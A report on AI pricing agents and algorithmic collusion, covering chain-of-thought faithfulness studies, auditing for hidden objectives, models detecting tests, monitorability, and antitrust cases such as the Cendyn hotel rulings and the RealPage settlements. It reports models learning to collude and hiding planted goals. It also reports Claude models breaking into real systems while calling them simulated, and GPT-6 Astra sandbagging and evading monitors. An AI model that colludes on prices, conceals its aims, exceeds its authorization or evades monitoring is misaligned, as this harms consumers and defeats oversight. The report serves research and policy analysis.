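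In the two-seller markets, a separate language model read the reasoning and listed every claim that one thing affected another, such as a rival's price affecting the seller's own sales. Lee and Park kept the claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. They then looked for actual causes in the record of prices, sales and profits, mainly using Granger causality. Under this method, a rival's price counts as a cause if knowing it today makes it easier to predict the seller's price tomorrow. The faithfulness score ranges from 0, when the stated and actual causes have nothing in common, to 1, when they match exactly.

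With three sellers, Lee and Park used a simpler comparison, between which rivals each seller mentioned and which sellers' prices helped predict the others'. The table shows five of the models. The two faithfulness scores measure different things, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Faithfulness, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Faithfulness, three sellers |
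|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | −1.57 | 0.33 |

Faithfulness did not consistently fall as the index rose, as it would if colluding models gave misleading reasons. GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness in both markets and still earned more than the competitive profit. Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and had a low faithfulness score with two sellers, but Llama also scored low there, and it undercut its own copy until both lost money. Lee and Park conclude that reading the chain of thought cannot be the only safeguard against collusion.

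The two-seller index is probably too high. Lee and Park give profits of 0.183 at the competitive price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, but their demand formula implies 0.22 and 0.34. With their figures, two sellers charging the competitive price would score 0.30 instead of 0. Lee and Park seem to have used these figures, because one of their averages is 1.04 and the index cannot exceed 1. If so, the correct values are about 0.78 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku 4.5. The three-seller benchmarks are nearly right, but each three-seller average comes from only six runs, and GPT-5's results varied widely.

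Sonnet's low faithfulness may also be weak evidence about its honesty. In a typical three-seller run, it settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. Granger causality can detect influence only when prices move, so it could find none even between sellers that would react sharply to a price cut. The three-year log in which both sellers always charged the high price has the same problem.

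### Honest reasons for high prices

Lee and Park also checked whether the models' stated attitude matched their behavior. They classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording, and classified each price the same way by whether it was below or above the rival's last price. In two-seller markets, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.03 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.10 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, while the other models scored 0.23 to 0.46. The measure is coarse, since it counts a seller that matches its rival at the monopoly price as neutral. Still, the Claude models' reasoning did not generally hide what they were doing.

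A pricing agent can explain its reasoning accurately and still charge a high price. Suppose a hotel's agent writes that the hotel across the street charges $200, that a cut to $180 would fill a few more rooms tonight, and that the other hotel would probably follow, so it is better to stay at $200. If this is true and is the agent's real reason, an authority that reads it has learned the strategy. But the law generally allows a human manager to reason the same way, as long as the two hotels have no agreement.

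Suppose instead that the agent writes only about the season and the weather but follows the other hotel's price. The authority then needs a better way to find the strategy, such as a forced price cut. In the first case, a forced cut would only confirm what the agent had already written, and the authority could not act unless the law changed.

Written reasoning is more useful when an agent considers conduct the law already forbids. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated business in which a model identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. It later moved toward similar coordination anyway, including by proposing to divide up products or set minimum prices. In a real case, such a record might give investigators the kind of evidence they usually look for in incriminating emails.

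### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers measure how well auditors find what a model does not disclose by planting something for them to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts and read answers did not.

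One unsuccessful team is weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. The data may have mattered more. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when earlier tools for reading a model's internals helped auditors win this kind of game, they did so by leading the auditors back to training data that was revealing.

*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviors. A language-model agent replaced the human teams and investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

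| What the agent could use | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the type of prompt |
| Conversation, plus a tool that adjusted activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the agent's performance because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Other tools for reading activations helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to investigate but slightly lowered success with the hardest. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group and 22.2% of the hardest.

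More access helped Marks's teams but did little for this agent. One difference is that the agent never saw the training data. It was also poor at using what it found. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code, where a skilled human might have followed the clue.

Anthropic has since tried a more direct way of reading activations. One copy of a model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. Without seeing the training data, auditors with this tool found a planted motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without the tool. Even with it, at least 85% of attempts failed. The descriptions sometimes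 include invented details, so Anthropic tries to confirm them with other methods before relying on them.

Access to a model's internals matters less if its written reasoning shows what it is doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models and had an agent look for them. Without access to internals, the agent found a bias more often when the model's chain of thought mentioned it more often (a correlation of 0.79).

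All these experiments probably make the auditor's job easier than it would be in a real market, because someone chose each behavior and could describe it in a sentence, so there was a correct answer to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behavior that arises gradually during ordinary training may be harder to detect. One example would be a pricing strategy learned from millions of transactions, which may have no short description.

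### How much access does an auditor need?

Goyal and colleagues found that how much internal access helps an auditor depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. They trained detectors for three kinds of audit and varied how much of the audited model each detector could see. More queries and larger detectors helped estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, while internal access added little. The difference was in the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needed to collect enough of them.

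Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a false answer above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.50. Detectors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, however much data they had. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers added about 0.19.

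By analogy, a competition authority could learn how a frozen pricing program responds to many situations just by querying it. But if the authority suspected that the answers came from a different program, more queries to the same source might not help, and it would have good reason to demand access to the internals.

The third audit looked for lies by language models. Detectors with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 examples, while those without internal access scored 0.90 after 3,000. With one layer and 3,000 examples, the score was 0.98, and adding deeper layers barely improved it. But these scores are for the kind of lie the detectors had trained on. On new kinds, the score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An authority that trained a detector on deliberate lies about facts could not assume that the detector would recognize a misleading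 reason for a price.

Auditors often have to accept whatever access a company offers. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of a 2026 security incident at OpenAI. The three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

### Models that recognize a test

Auditors assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. A model that detects the test may behave better than usual, and the auditor will approve behavior that customers never see. Q-learning programs don't have this problem, because their tables contain only prices. A language model also reads its instructions and any surrounding text, which may look artificial during a test.

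Anthropic used its activation-reading tool to check whether models suspected they were being tested without saying so. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the tool's descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to study. The tool can be wrong, and a suspicion does not prove that the model changed its behavior. But the gap is large enough that an auditor cannot assume a model believes a situation is real just because its chain of thought doesn't mention a test.

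For pricing, a good precaution would be to copy the real market and change only one price, as Tran and Yu did for other reasons in their simulations. This should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented market would.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, or at least write that it is one. During security exercises in 2026, some Claude models broke into real companies' systems. One of them repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had written.

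Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment. It added signs that the target was real to the record, just before the point where the model committed to a harmful plan, and reran the model from there. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the unauthorized step in about 45% of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when the text stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

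This tests a stated reason better than comparing it with past behavior does, because it changes the supposed reason and checks whether the action changes too. An auditor could do this by editing the hotel agent's notes to predict that the other hotel would ignore a price cut. If the agent still kept its price at $200, the risk of retaliation was probably not the reason.

The same incident also showed a weakness in automated monitoring. Anthropic later ran a new monitor, which reads chains of thought, on the record of the incident. The monitor missed it because the model's reasoning led it to classify the harm as not real. Other monitors, which could block actions as they happened, caught this kind of behavior. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that the models might act this way.

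### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI measures the monitorability of its models. Its documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's longer report on the model, quoted by The Stack, calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

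In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately perform badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. If those flags depend on reading the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from missed cases.

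Regulators would also learn little about the hotel agent from OpenAI's measure. Keeping a price at $200 because a rival would follow a cut is not misbehavior under most rules, so a model could explain this strategy in full without writing anything incriminating.

The design of future models will partly determine how readable they are. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes anything. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they were not necessarily worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead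 work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

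## Who is liable when nobody chose the strategy

Even an authority that knows why the hotel agent keeps its price at $200 probably can't fine either hotel for it. Cartel law in the US and Europe prohibits coordination between competitors, and a high price alone does not prove it. The two managers never spoke, and neither chose the strategy. Whether they are liable depends on what counts as an agreement and on what each manager knew.

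### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". US courts read this as requiring an agreement, which they describe as a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal per se, so courts do not ask whether the prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

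Competitors can also arrive at high prices separately. In a town with two petrol stations, each owner can see the other's prices and knows that the other would quickly match a cut, so both may keep their prices high without ever discussing it. Their customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, but each owner has only responded sensibly to public information. US courts call this conscious parallelism and allow it, partly because they don't want to punish independent decisions.

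Outsiders rarely find a written agreement, so courts let them argue from circumstances. They have to show that the competitors behaved alike and then add further evidence, known as plus factors. The Third Circuit, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), listed three kinds:

- a motive to fix prices
- conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market
- signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances

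The regret audit measures the profit a seller gave up by not undercutting its rival, which is close to the second factor. But the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the first two factors may only describe how a market with few sellers works. Both petrol stations would like high prices, and each passes up a quick gain because it expects the other to respond. A failed audit would therefore help a plaintiff, but it probably would not win the case without evidence of an understanding between the sellers.

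### Four scenarios for pricing software

The CMA sorts pricing software using four scenarios that Ezrachi and Stucke developed. For each scenario, the table gives an example and the position under cartel law.

| Scenario | Example | What connects the competitors | Position under cartel law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a cartel | Two poster sellers agree not to undercut each other and set their repricing tools accordingly | An agreement between people | Illegal |
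| Shared hub | Competing hotels send private data to one vendor and follow its recommendations | What they understand about the vendor's service | Can be illegal, depending on the evidence |
| Predictable reactions | Two shops separately install tools that match any price cut within minutes | Each can predict how the other will react | Hard to reach without a common understanding |
| Autonomous learning | Two booksellers' programs learn to keep prices high | Nothing that either owner knows about | Unsettled, with no obvious agreement |

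Liability is easy to assign in the first scenario because the software only does what people agreed. In the UK poster case, one seller, GB eye, reported the cartel and received immunity, while the other, Trod, was fined £163,371, according to Mondaq.

The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that people write the rules in the third scenario, whereas in the fourth the coordination comes from learning. In the third, an authority can ask a shop why it chose a tool that matches every price cut, and the answer might reveal an understanding with the other shop. In the fourth, the booksellers can say only that they wanted more profit. So far, the most important court rulings concern the second scenario.

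### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Two US appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. In both, guests claimed that the software had helped the hotels overcharge them.

Lawyers often describe such a case as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and its contracts with the hotels as the spokes. Sharing a vendor does not by itself make the hotels part of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, so the guests must also prove there is a rim, which is an agreement among the hotels themselves.

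The Las Vegas guests first argued that the hotels had conspired with each other, and then that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn unreasonably restrained trade. A Nevada court dismissed both arguments (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025). On appeal, the guests pursued only the second. Judge Bea's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) held that competing hotels did not break Section 1 merely by independently buying licenses for the same software. The contracts left every hotel free to set its own prices.

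The Atlantic City guests continued to argue that there was a conspiracy. A New Jersey court dismissed their case in 2024 because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

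| | Gibson (Las Vegas) | Cornish-Adebiyi (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Argument on appeal | The separate contracts together restrained trade | The hotels agreed with each other through the vendor |
| Competitors' private data | No claim that the software used it to set rivals' prices | Allegedly pooled and used for every hotel's recommendations |
| Recommended prices | No claim that hotels had to accept them | Allegedly accepted about 90% of the time |
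| Outcome | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Dismissal reversed, July 2026 |

According to the Atlantic City complaint, the hotels' computers continuously send current room prices and occupancy to Cendyn's Rainmaker software. Rainmaker combines them with similar data from competitors and uploads new prices several times a day. A hotel can override a price, but allegedly only with special permission, and Cendyn scores each hotel on how often it overrides prices.

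The 90% acceptance rate is not strong evidence by itself. A hotel might accept most recommendations because they are good, as a driver follows most of a navigation system's directions. The rate is stronger evidence if the hotel knew that its competitors' private data had shaped the recommendations and expected those competitors to follow their own recommendations too.

The hotels had also adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, which the New Jersey court considered too spread out to count as acting alike. The Third Circuit focused instead on how the hotels used the software from 2018 onward. The court added that such software adapts to new data, so collusion could begin long after a hotel installs it. That reasoning would matter in any case about a learned strategy, because the purchase date is weak evidence of what the software does years later.

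### An inference that learning software would weaken

The guests claim that the Atlantic City hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. On these figures, room revenue would have risen by about 19%. That might have suited an ordinary hotel, but a casino-hotel also needs guests at its gambling tables. The court cites New Jersey figures for 2017 in which casinos brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue and rooms only 11%.

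The Third Circuit reasoned that a casino-hotel would leave rooms empty only if it was confident that its competitors would not undercut it. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

The experiments with Q-learning programs suggest another explanation for high prices and empty rooms, since those programs also passed up profitable price cuts without sharing data or communicating. If each hotel had used separate learning software, this pattern would be much weaker evidence that its managers had agreed to anything. The alleged data pooling in Atlantic City makes the inference of an agreement more convincing. However, the Hard Rock hotel did not fit the pattern, as its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

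None of this has been through a trial. At this stage, a US court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. The Third Circuit stressed that it had reached no conclusion about how Rainmaker works. It also said the guests did not have to explain the software before they had a chance to obtain evidence about it. That helps anyone suing over software that outsiders can't inspect, but the guests will still have to prove their claims.

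### Do the two rulings conflict?

Arnold & Porter thinks the rulings are largely compatible because the guests made different claims. The Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if the guests in that case had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. The Atlantic City guests allege something close to that.

Critics still think the Las Vegas ruling was wrong. The American Antitrust Institute, which had supported the guests earlier in the appeal, asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Its *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) objects to the court's requirement that guests show a causal link between the contracts and a restraint of trade. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026, so the ruling stands.

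Goerlich, Powell and colleagues at Willkie Farr & Gallagher suggested in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) that the Atlantic City case could lead to Supreme Court review. Morrison Foerster's later review of the third quarter, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), discusses the ruling and mentions no rehearing, so the ruling also appears to stand.

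Neither ruling covers strategies that separate systems learn independently. The Atlantic City case depends on the allegation that staff at each hotel knew its prices drew on all the hotels' private data, and knew that staff at the other hotels understood this too. The allegation doesn't require anyone at the hotels to have known how Rainmaker calculated a price.

The Third Circuit explained why the software made no difference with an example from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She imagined a man named Bob who collects confidential pricing plans from every company in a market and tells each one what to charge. If Bob is not allowed to do this, using an algorithm to do it is probably not allowed either.

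But suppose that every Atlantic City hotel rented software from a different vendor, that the software used only public room prices, and that prices rose just as much. The hotels would still have a motive and would still be passing up guests. However, the guests' case would be much weaker, because there would be no shared intermediary, no pooled data and no common plan that anyone knew about.

### Eturas and the European investigations

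European law prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, even if they never settle on a definite plan. UK law has a similar rule.

The leading case on shared software is Eturas, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in January 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through one online booking platform. The platform's administrator sent them a message about a cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the system. As Mondaq reports, the court held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it, even without a formal agreement among themselves. An agency could rebut the presumption that it had taken part if it publicly distanced itself from the cap or reported it to the authorities.

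In Europe, a company that knows about a restriction and says nothing can therefore be liable. But the travel agencies had received a message describing a simple rule, and nobody could have written one to the two booksellers because nobody knew the rule in their case. The booksellers would be closer to the travel agencies if a vendor had told both of them that its program avoids price wars whenever a competitor also installs it. A bookseller that read this and kept using the program would find it harder to claim ignorance.

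Current European investigations may clarify some of this. On March 2, 2026, the UK's CMA opened its first major case about information sharing through algorithms, which concerns hotels and fits the shared-hub scenario. Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing. According to Mondaq, a Commission official said in March 2026 that it was reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale for warning signs. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the Commission's cases involve independent learning.

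The Dutch competition authority began a study of airline pricing in July 2025 that includes the risk of tacit coordination between algorithms, but it has not found any unlawful conduct. Germany has prohibited a major online platform from using algorithms to control independent sellers' prices. It treated these controls as an abuse of dominance, which a company can commit without an agreement with anyone else. This approach would not work against two small booksellers, neither of which dominates the market.

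### When several people each know part of the answer

Knowledge matters a great deal in these cases, and it may be divided among several people. At the vendor, a data scientist may know that the software combines all its clients' data, and an account manager may know which competing hotels have signed up. A hotel's revenue manager knows that the hotel almost always accepts the recommended price. Together, these facts could support a hub-and-spoke case, even though each is unremarkable alone.

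Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, accepted on September 22, 2026 that no single employee may know all the facts, according to Morrison Foerster. But because the knowledge is spread across engineers, salespeople, vendors and executives, more people can report what they know. A traditional cartel might be known only to a few executives with good reasons to keep quiet.

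The department's leniency program protects the first company to report a cartel and cooperate, along with its cooperating employees, from criminal conviction. A company can request a marker, which holds its place in line while it gathers information. Glad urged companies to request one at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they finish an internal investigation.

The other incentive is a reward for individuals, which the department introduced in July 2025. Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) describes the first payment, announced in January 2026. An anonymous person received $1 million, just over 30% of the $3.28 million penalty, for reporting bid rigging in online used-car auctions. The company, EBLOCK, had inherited the scheme when it acquired another auction platform and failed to stop it immediately.

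The department runs the rewards program with the US Postal Service, so the reported conduct has to affect the Postal Service in some way. Axinn's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026) describes this condition as easy to meet, and the used-car case suggests that it is.

In an earlier speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad called the result a second race, between a company and its own staff. If an engineer warns her managers that their software is using competitors' private data, they risk losing their chance of leniency if they spend weeks discussing it, because she might report it first. This partly offsets a company's incentive not to examine its own system.

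Officials say the program has produced a "frenzy" of tips, but that is their own description. The first reward came in a case where people had rigged bids, so it is not evidence that rewards will uncover harmful pricing software.

Neither incentive does much to expose independently learned strategies. Suppose an engineer at one of the booksellers runs a forced-deviation test and discovers that the program punishes price cuts. Unless the booksellers had some kind of understanding, she has no cartel to report, and her employer doesn't need leniency because it hasn't committed the offense that leniency covers.

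### Can an operator blame the model?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that companies are responsible for the tools they use. A bookseller chooses its software, gives it a goal, keeps the profits and can switch it off. Excusing the bookseller for not understanding the software would reward ignorance. The law already makes companies answer for employees who disobey instructions, and it seems odd to be more lenient when software raises profits as the company set it to do.

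Glad similarly argues that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, regardless of who wrote the code. He adds that the government has to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the defendant knew it was a crime. A company that blames its model will face more questions about what its staff knew.

This argument works well when somebody has done something illegal. If a bookseller's employee secretly fixes prices with a competitor, the bookseller can be liable because the employee broke the law. But if the employee leaves a price alone after working out that cutting it would start a price war, there is no offense to hold the bookseller responsible for, and the same is true if software makes that decision. Glad's example involves two competitors that feed private data into the same model, and he says such cases depend on whether the competitors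 had an agreement.

The opposing argument is that the booksellers could hardly have had a common understanding when neither knew the other had installed a learning program. They also could not have predicted the result, since chance alone could change it in Wu and Zeevi's simulations.

Fair warning matters here because a Sherman Act violation can be a crime, for which an individual can face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If courts stretched the word "agreement" to include whatever two programs learn to do, a shopkeeper who installed ordinary software could be prosecuted because of how it happened to interact with a rival's program.

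A court could answer that the agreement is between the programs. Each responds to the other's price cuts, and Harrington uses "collusion" to mean a strategy of rewards and punishments. The court would have to explain why this behavior is illegal when software does it, since the law permits the owners of the two petrol stations to respond to each other in the same way.

The second argument is stronger under current law, but the first is a better argument for changing the law, because customers pay the same high price whether or not the seller expected it. A new rule could require operators to correct such prices without treating them as criminals.

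### Ignorance that does not last

An operator that starts out ignorant of its program's strategy may later come to understand it. Suppose one bookseller notices after a year that its competitor never undercuts it for long, guesses that the competitor also uses a learning program, and keeps its own. It now has a good idea of why profits are high, but it has still acted alone, so it has probably not joined a conspiracy. If the two owners then meet at a trade fair and each promises to keep their program running, a prosecutor has an agreement to prove, even though the programs and prices are the same as before.

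Language models raise a similar problem because thousands of companies may use the same one. Glad points out that most AI providers, according to their published terms, train their models by default on what users type in. He suggests that if two hotels know this and both enter confidential room prices, the model could become a hub.

Running a cartel this way seems difficult, because the hotels' data would be a tiny part of the model's training data and today's room prices may be useless by the time the provider releases a new version. Agents using the same model might instead respond similarly to the same public information, and Xu and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. In that case, a court that looked for pooled private data, as the Third Circuit did, would find none.

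### Fixing a market without proving an understanding

The UK can address coordination even when nobody has broken cartel law. In a market investigation, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examines how competition works across a market and can order changes. The CMA says it may be able to remedy problems caused by coordination without establishing whether the companies reached a common understanding, or whether it was tacit or explicit.

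Suppose the CMA found that margins rose in towns where every petrol station had installed pricing software, as researchers found in Germany. In a cartel case, it would have to show what connected the stations, but in a market investigation it could concentrate on whether the software was weakening competition and how to restore it. The CMA could then act even if the owners knew nothing about the strategy.

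The CMA mentions this power in connection with predictable reactions, but the reasoning applies just as well to autonomous learning, because the remedy doesn't depend on who designed the behavior. The CMA may also have better evidence than before. Paul, Weiss note that a 2024 law strengthened its investigative powers, including by letting it test algorithms directly. It could then see how the stations' software responds to a simulated price cut.

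A market investigation leads to changes in how a market works, not to fines for companies' past conduct, so stations would keep the profits they had already made. It also requires a lot of work and can take more than a year, by which time a learning system may have changed its strategy. A few shops with unusually high prices would rarely justify that effort.

Even if the CMA did not have to prove an agreement, it would still have to decide what to order, and for that it would need some idea of which change would bring prices down. A ban on the software would be crude, and hiding competitors' prices from it would not have worked on Courthoud's programs.

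## Restricting data and pricing rules before harm occurs

A regulator can limit what a program is able to learn even if it cannot tell what the program has learned so far. It can restrict the data the program sees, the tools that competitors share, or the strategies the program may use. These rules apply before customers have overpaid, and nobody has to work out the program's strategy first.

Harrington's two booksellers are a hard case for these rules because their programs run separately and use only public prices. Courthoud's self-punishing programs are an even harder case because each had only its own last price as input.

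### Private data and the RealPage settlements

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used competing landlords' rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

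The department filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. It treats recommending a rent differently from training the models behind the recommendation.

| Activity | Main limit on RealPage |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | It can use the landlord's own data and public data, but generally not competing landlords' private data |
| Training its models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases |
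| Distinguishing between places | Its three current models can compare states, but new models trained on private data can use only nationwide patterns |
| Surveying landlords | It cannot collect private data by phone or email for its pricing software |
| Limiting price changes | The landlord sets the limits, which must be the same for increases and decreases |

The last rule responds to a claim that the software let recommended rents rise above a ceiling but never fall below a floor. The rules also have exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of history, the software can use private data from another owner's building, provided that building is in a different metropolitan area and the landlord has no comparable building of its own.

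The department chooses a monitor, whom RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, and the department can extend that term by up to 18 months. The department can also inspect the software's code and demand documents that explain how RealPage trained the software and how it sets prices. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them.

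Several landlords have settled too. Greystar paid nine states $7 million and accepted a monitor for any other pricing software it uses, according to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*. LivCor settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a court let a group of states continue their case against RealPage and three landlords. In October, a judge approved about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026).

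A monitor can check compliance with most of the data rules without understanding the pricing strategy. For example, it can check the records to see whether a competitor's leases from last month went into a recommendation.

The rules may still leave room for coordination. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) warned that one ambiguous definition might let RealPage keep combining private data from all its own clients. Although the Justice Department's explanation limits recommendations to public data and the landlord's own private data, RealPage has an incentive to choose the more permissive reading.

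Landlords can also enter data about their competitors into the software themselves. Bisnow reports that the software can use such data for that landlord's rents, although RealPage cannot ask for it. In a city with a few large landlords who already talk to each other, these entries could replace much of the data that RealPage is no longer allowed to pool.

A shared program can coordinate prices even without private data. The American Antitrust Institute imagines RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20% increase to every client in a city. A landlord who expects competitors to receive similar advice could safely raise rents by 10%. If every client did the same, all their tenants would pay more even though no landlord had accepted the recommendation.

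RealPage said the settlement's terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned, according to Common Dreams. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the settlement a sham because companies can also fix prices using public data.

### When hiding prices makes things worse

The RealPage terms would not affect the two booksellers, because their programs need no private data. A stricter rule could bar pricing software from using rivals' prices, even public ones, but Courthoud's programs kept prices high without using rivals' prices.

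Hiding rivals' prices from pricing programs could even raise prices. Harrington cites work by Cooper and co-authors in which programs that did not use rivals' prices charged more than the competitive price because they estimated demand incorrectly.

Suppose two shops sell similar lamps, which for simplicity cost them nothing. Each shop sells 100 lamps, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. They sell 60 lamps each when both charge $40, and 70 each when both charge $30. If their prices have always moved together, a program that uses only its own shop's prices and sales will estimate that a $10 cut brings 10 extra sales, but a cut by one shop alone would bring 20. The program will therefore set a price of $50, which is the monopoly price, while competition would lead to about $33.

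In this case the shops need more information about each other, which fits Wu and Zeevi's finding that prices become competitive when sellers take rivals' prices into account. A rule that hides public prices would therefore do harm in some markets and help in others, and a regulator could not tell which without knowing how the programs learn.

### Limits on shared pricing tools

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, is about pricing tools that competitors share. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the California Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to the gasoline industry, explains that the law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people or companies use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise affect prices or other commercial terms. A program that two petrol stations both rent could easily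 fit this definition, even if it uses only public prices.

Under the California Legislature's *AB 325*, using such a program is illegal only as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. The law also forbids coercing someone into adopting a recommended price. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may therefore add little to what California already prohibited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, also described it as a clarification.

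Earlier drafts were broader. One, from the California Legislature (2025), would have banned any pricing algorithm that used private competitor data or had been trained on it. Another, in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 325*, covered processes that handle "substantially similar data" and perform a similar function. That might have included the booksellers' separate programs, since both used the same public prices.

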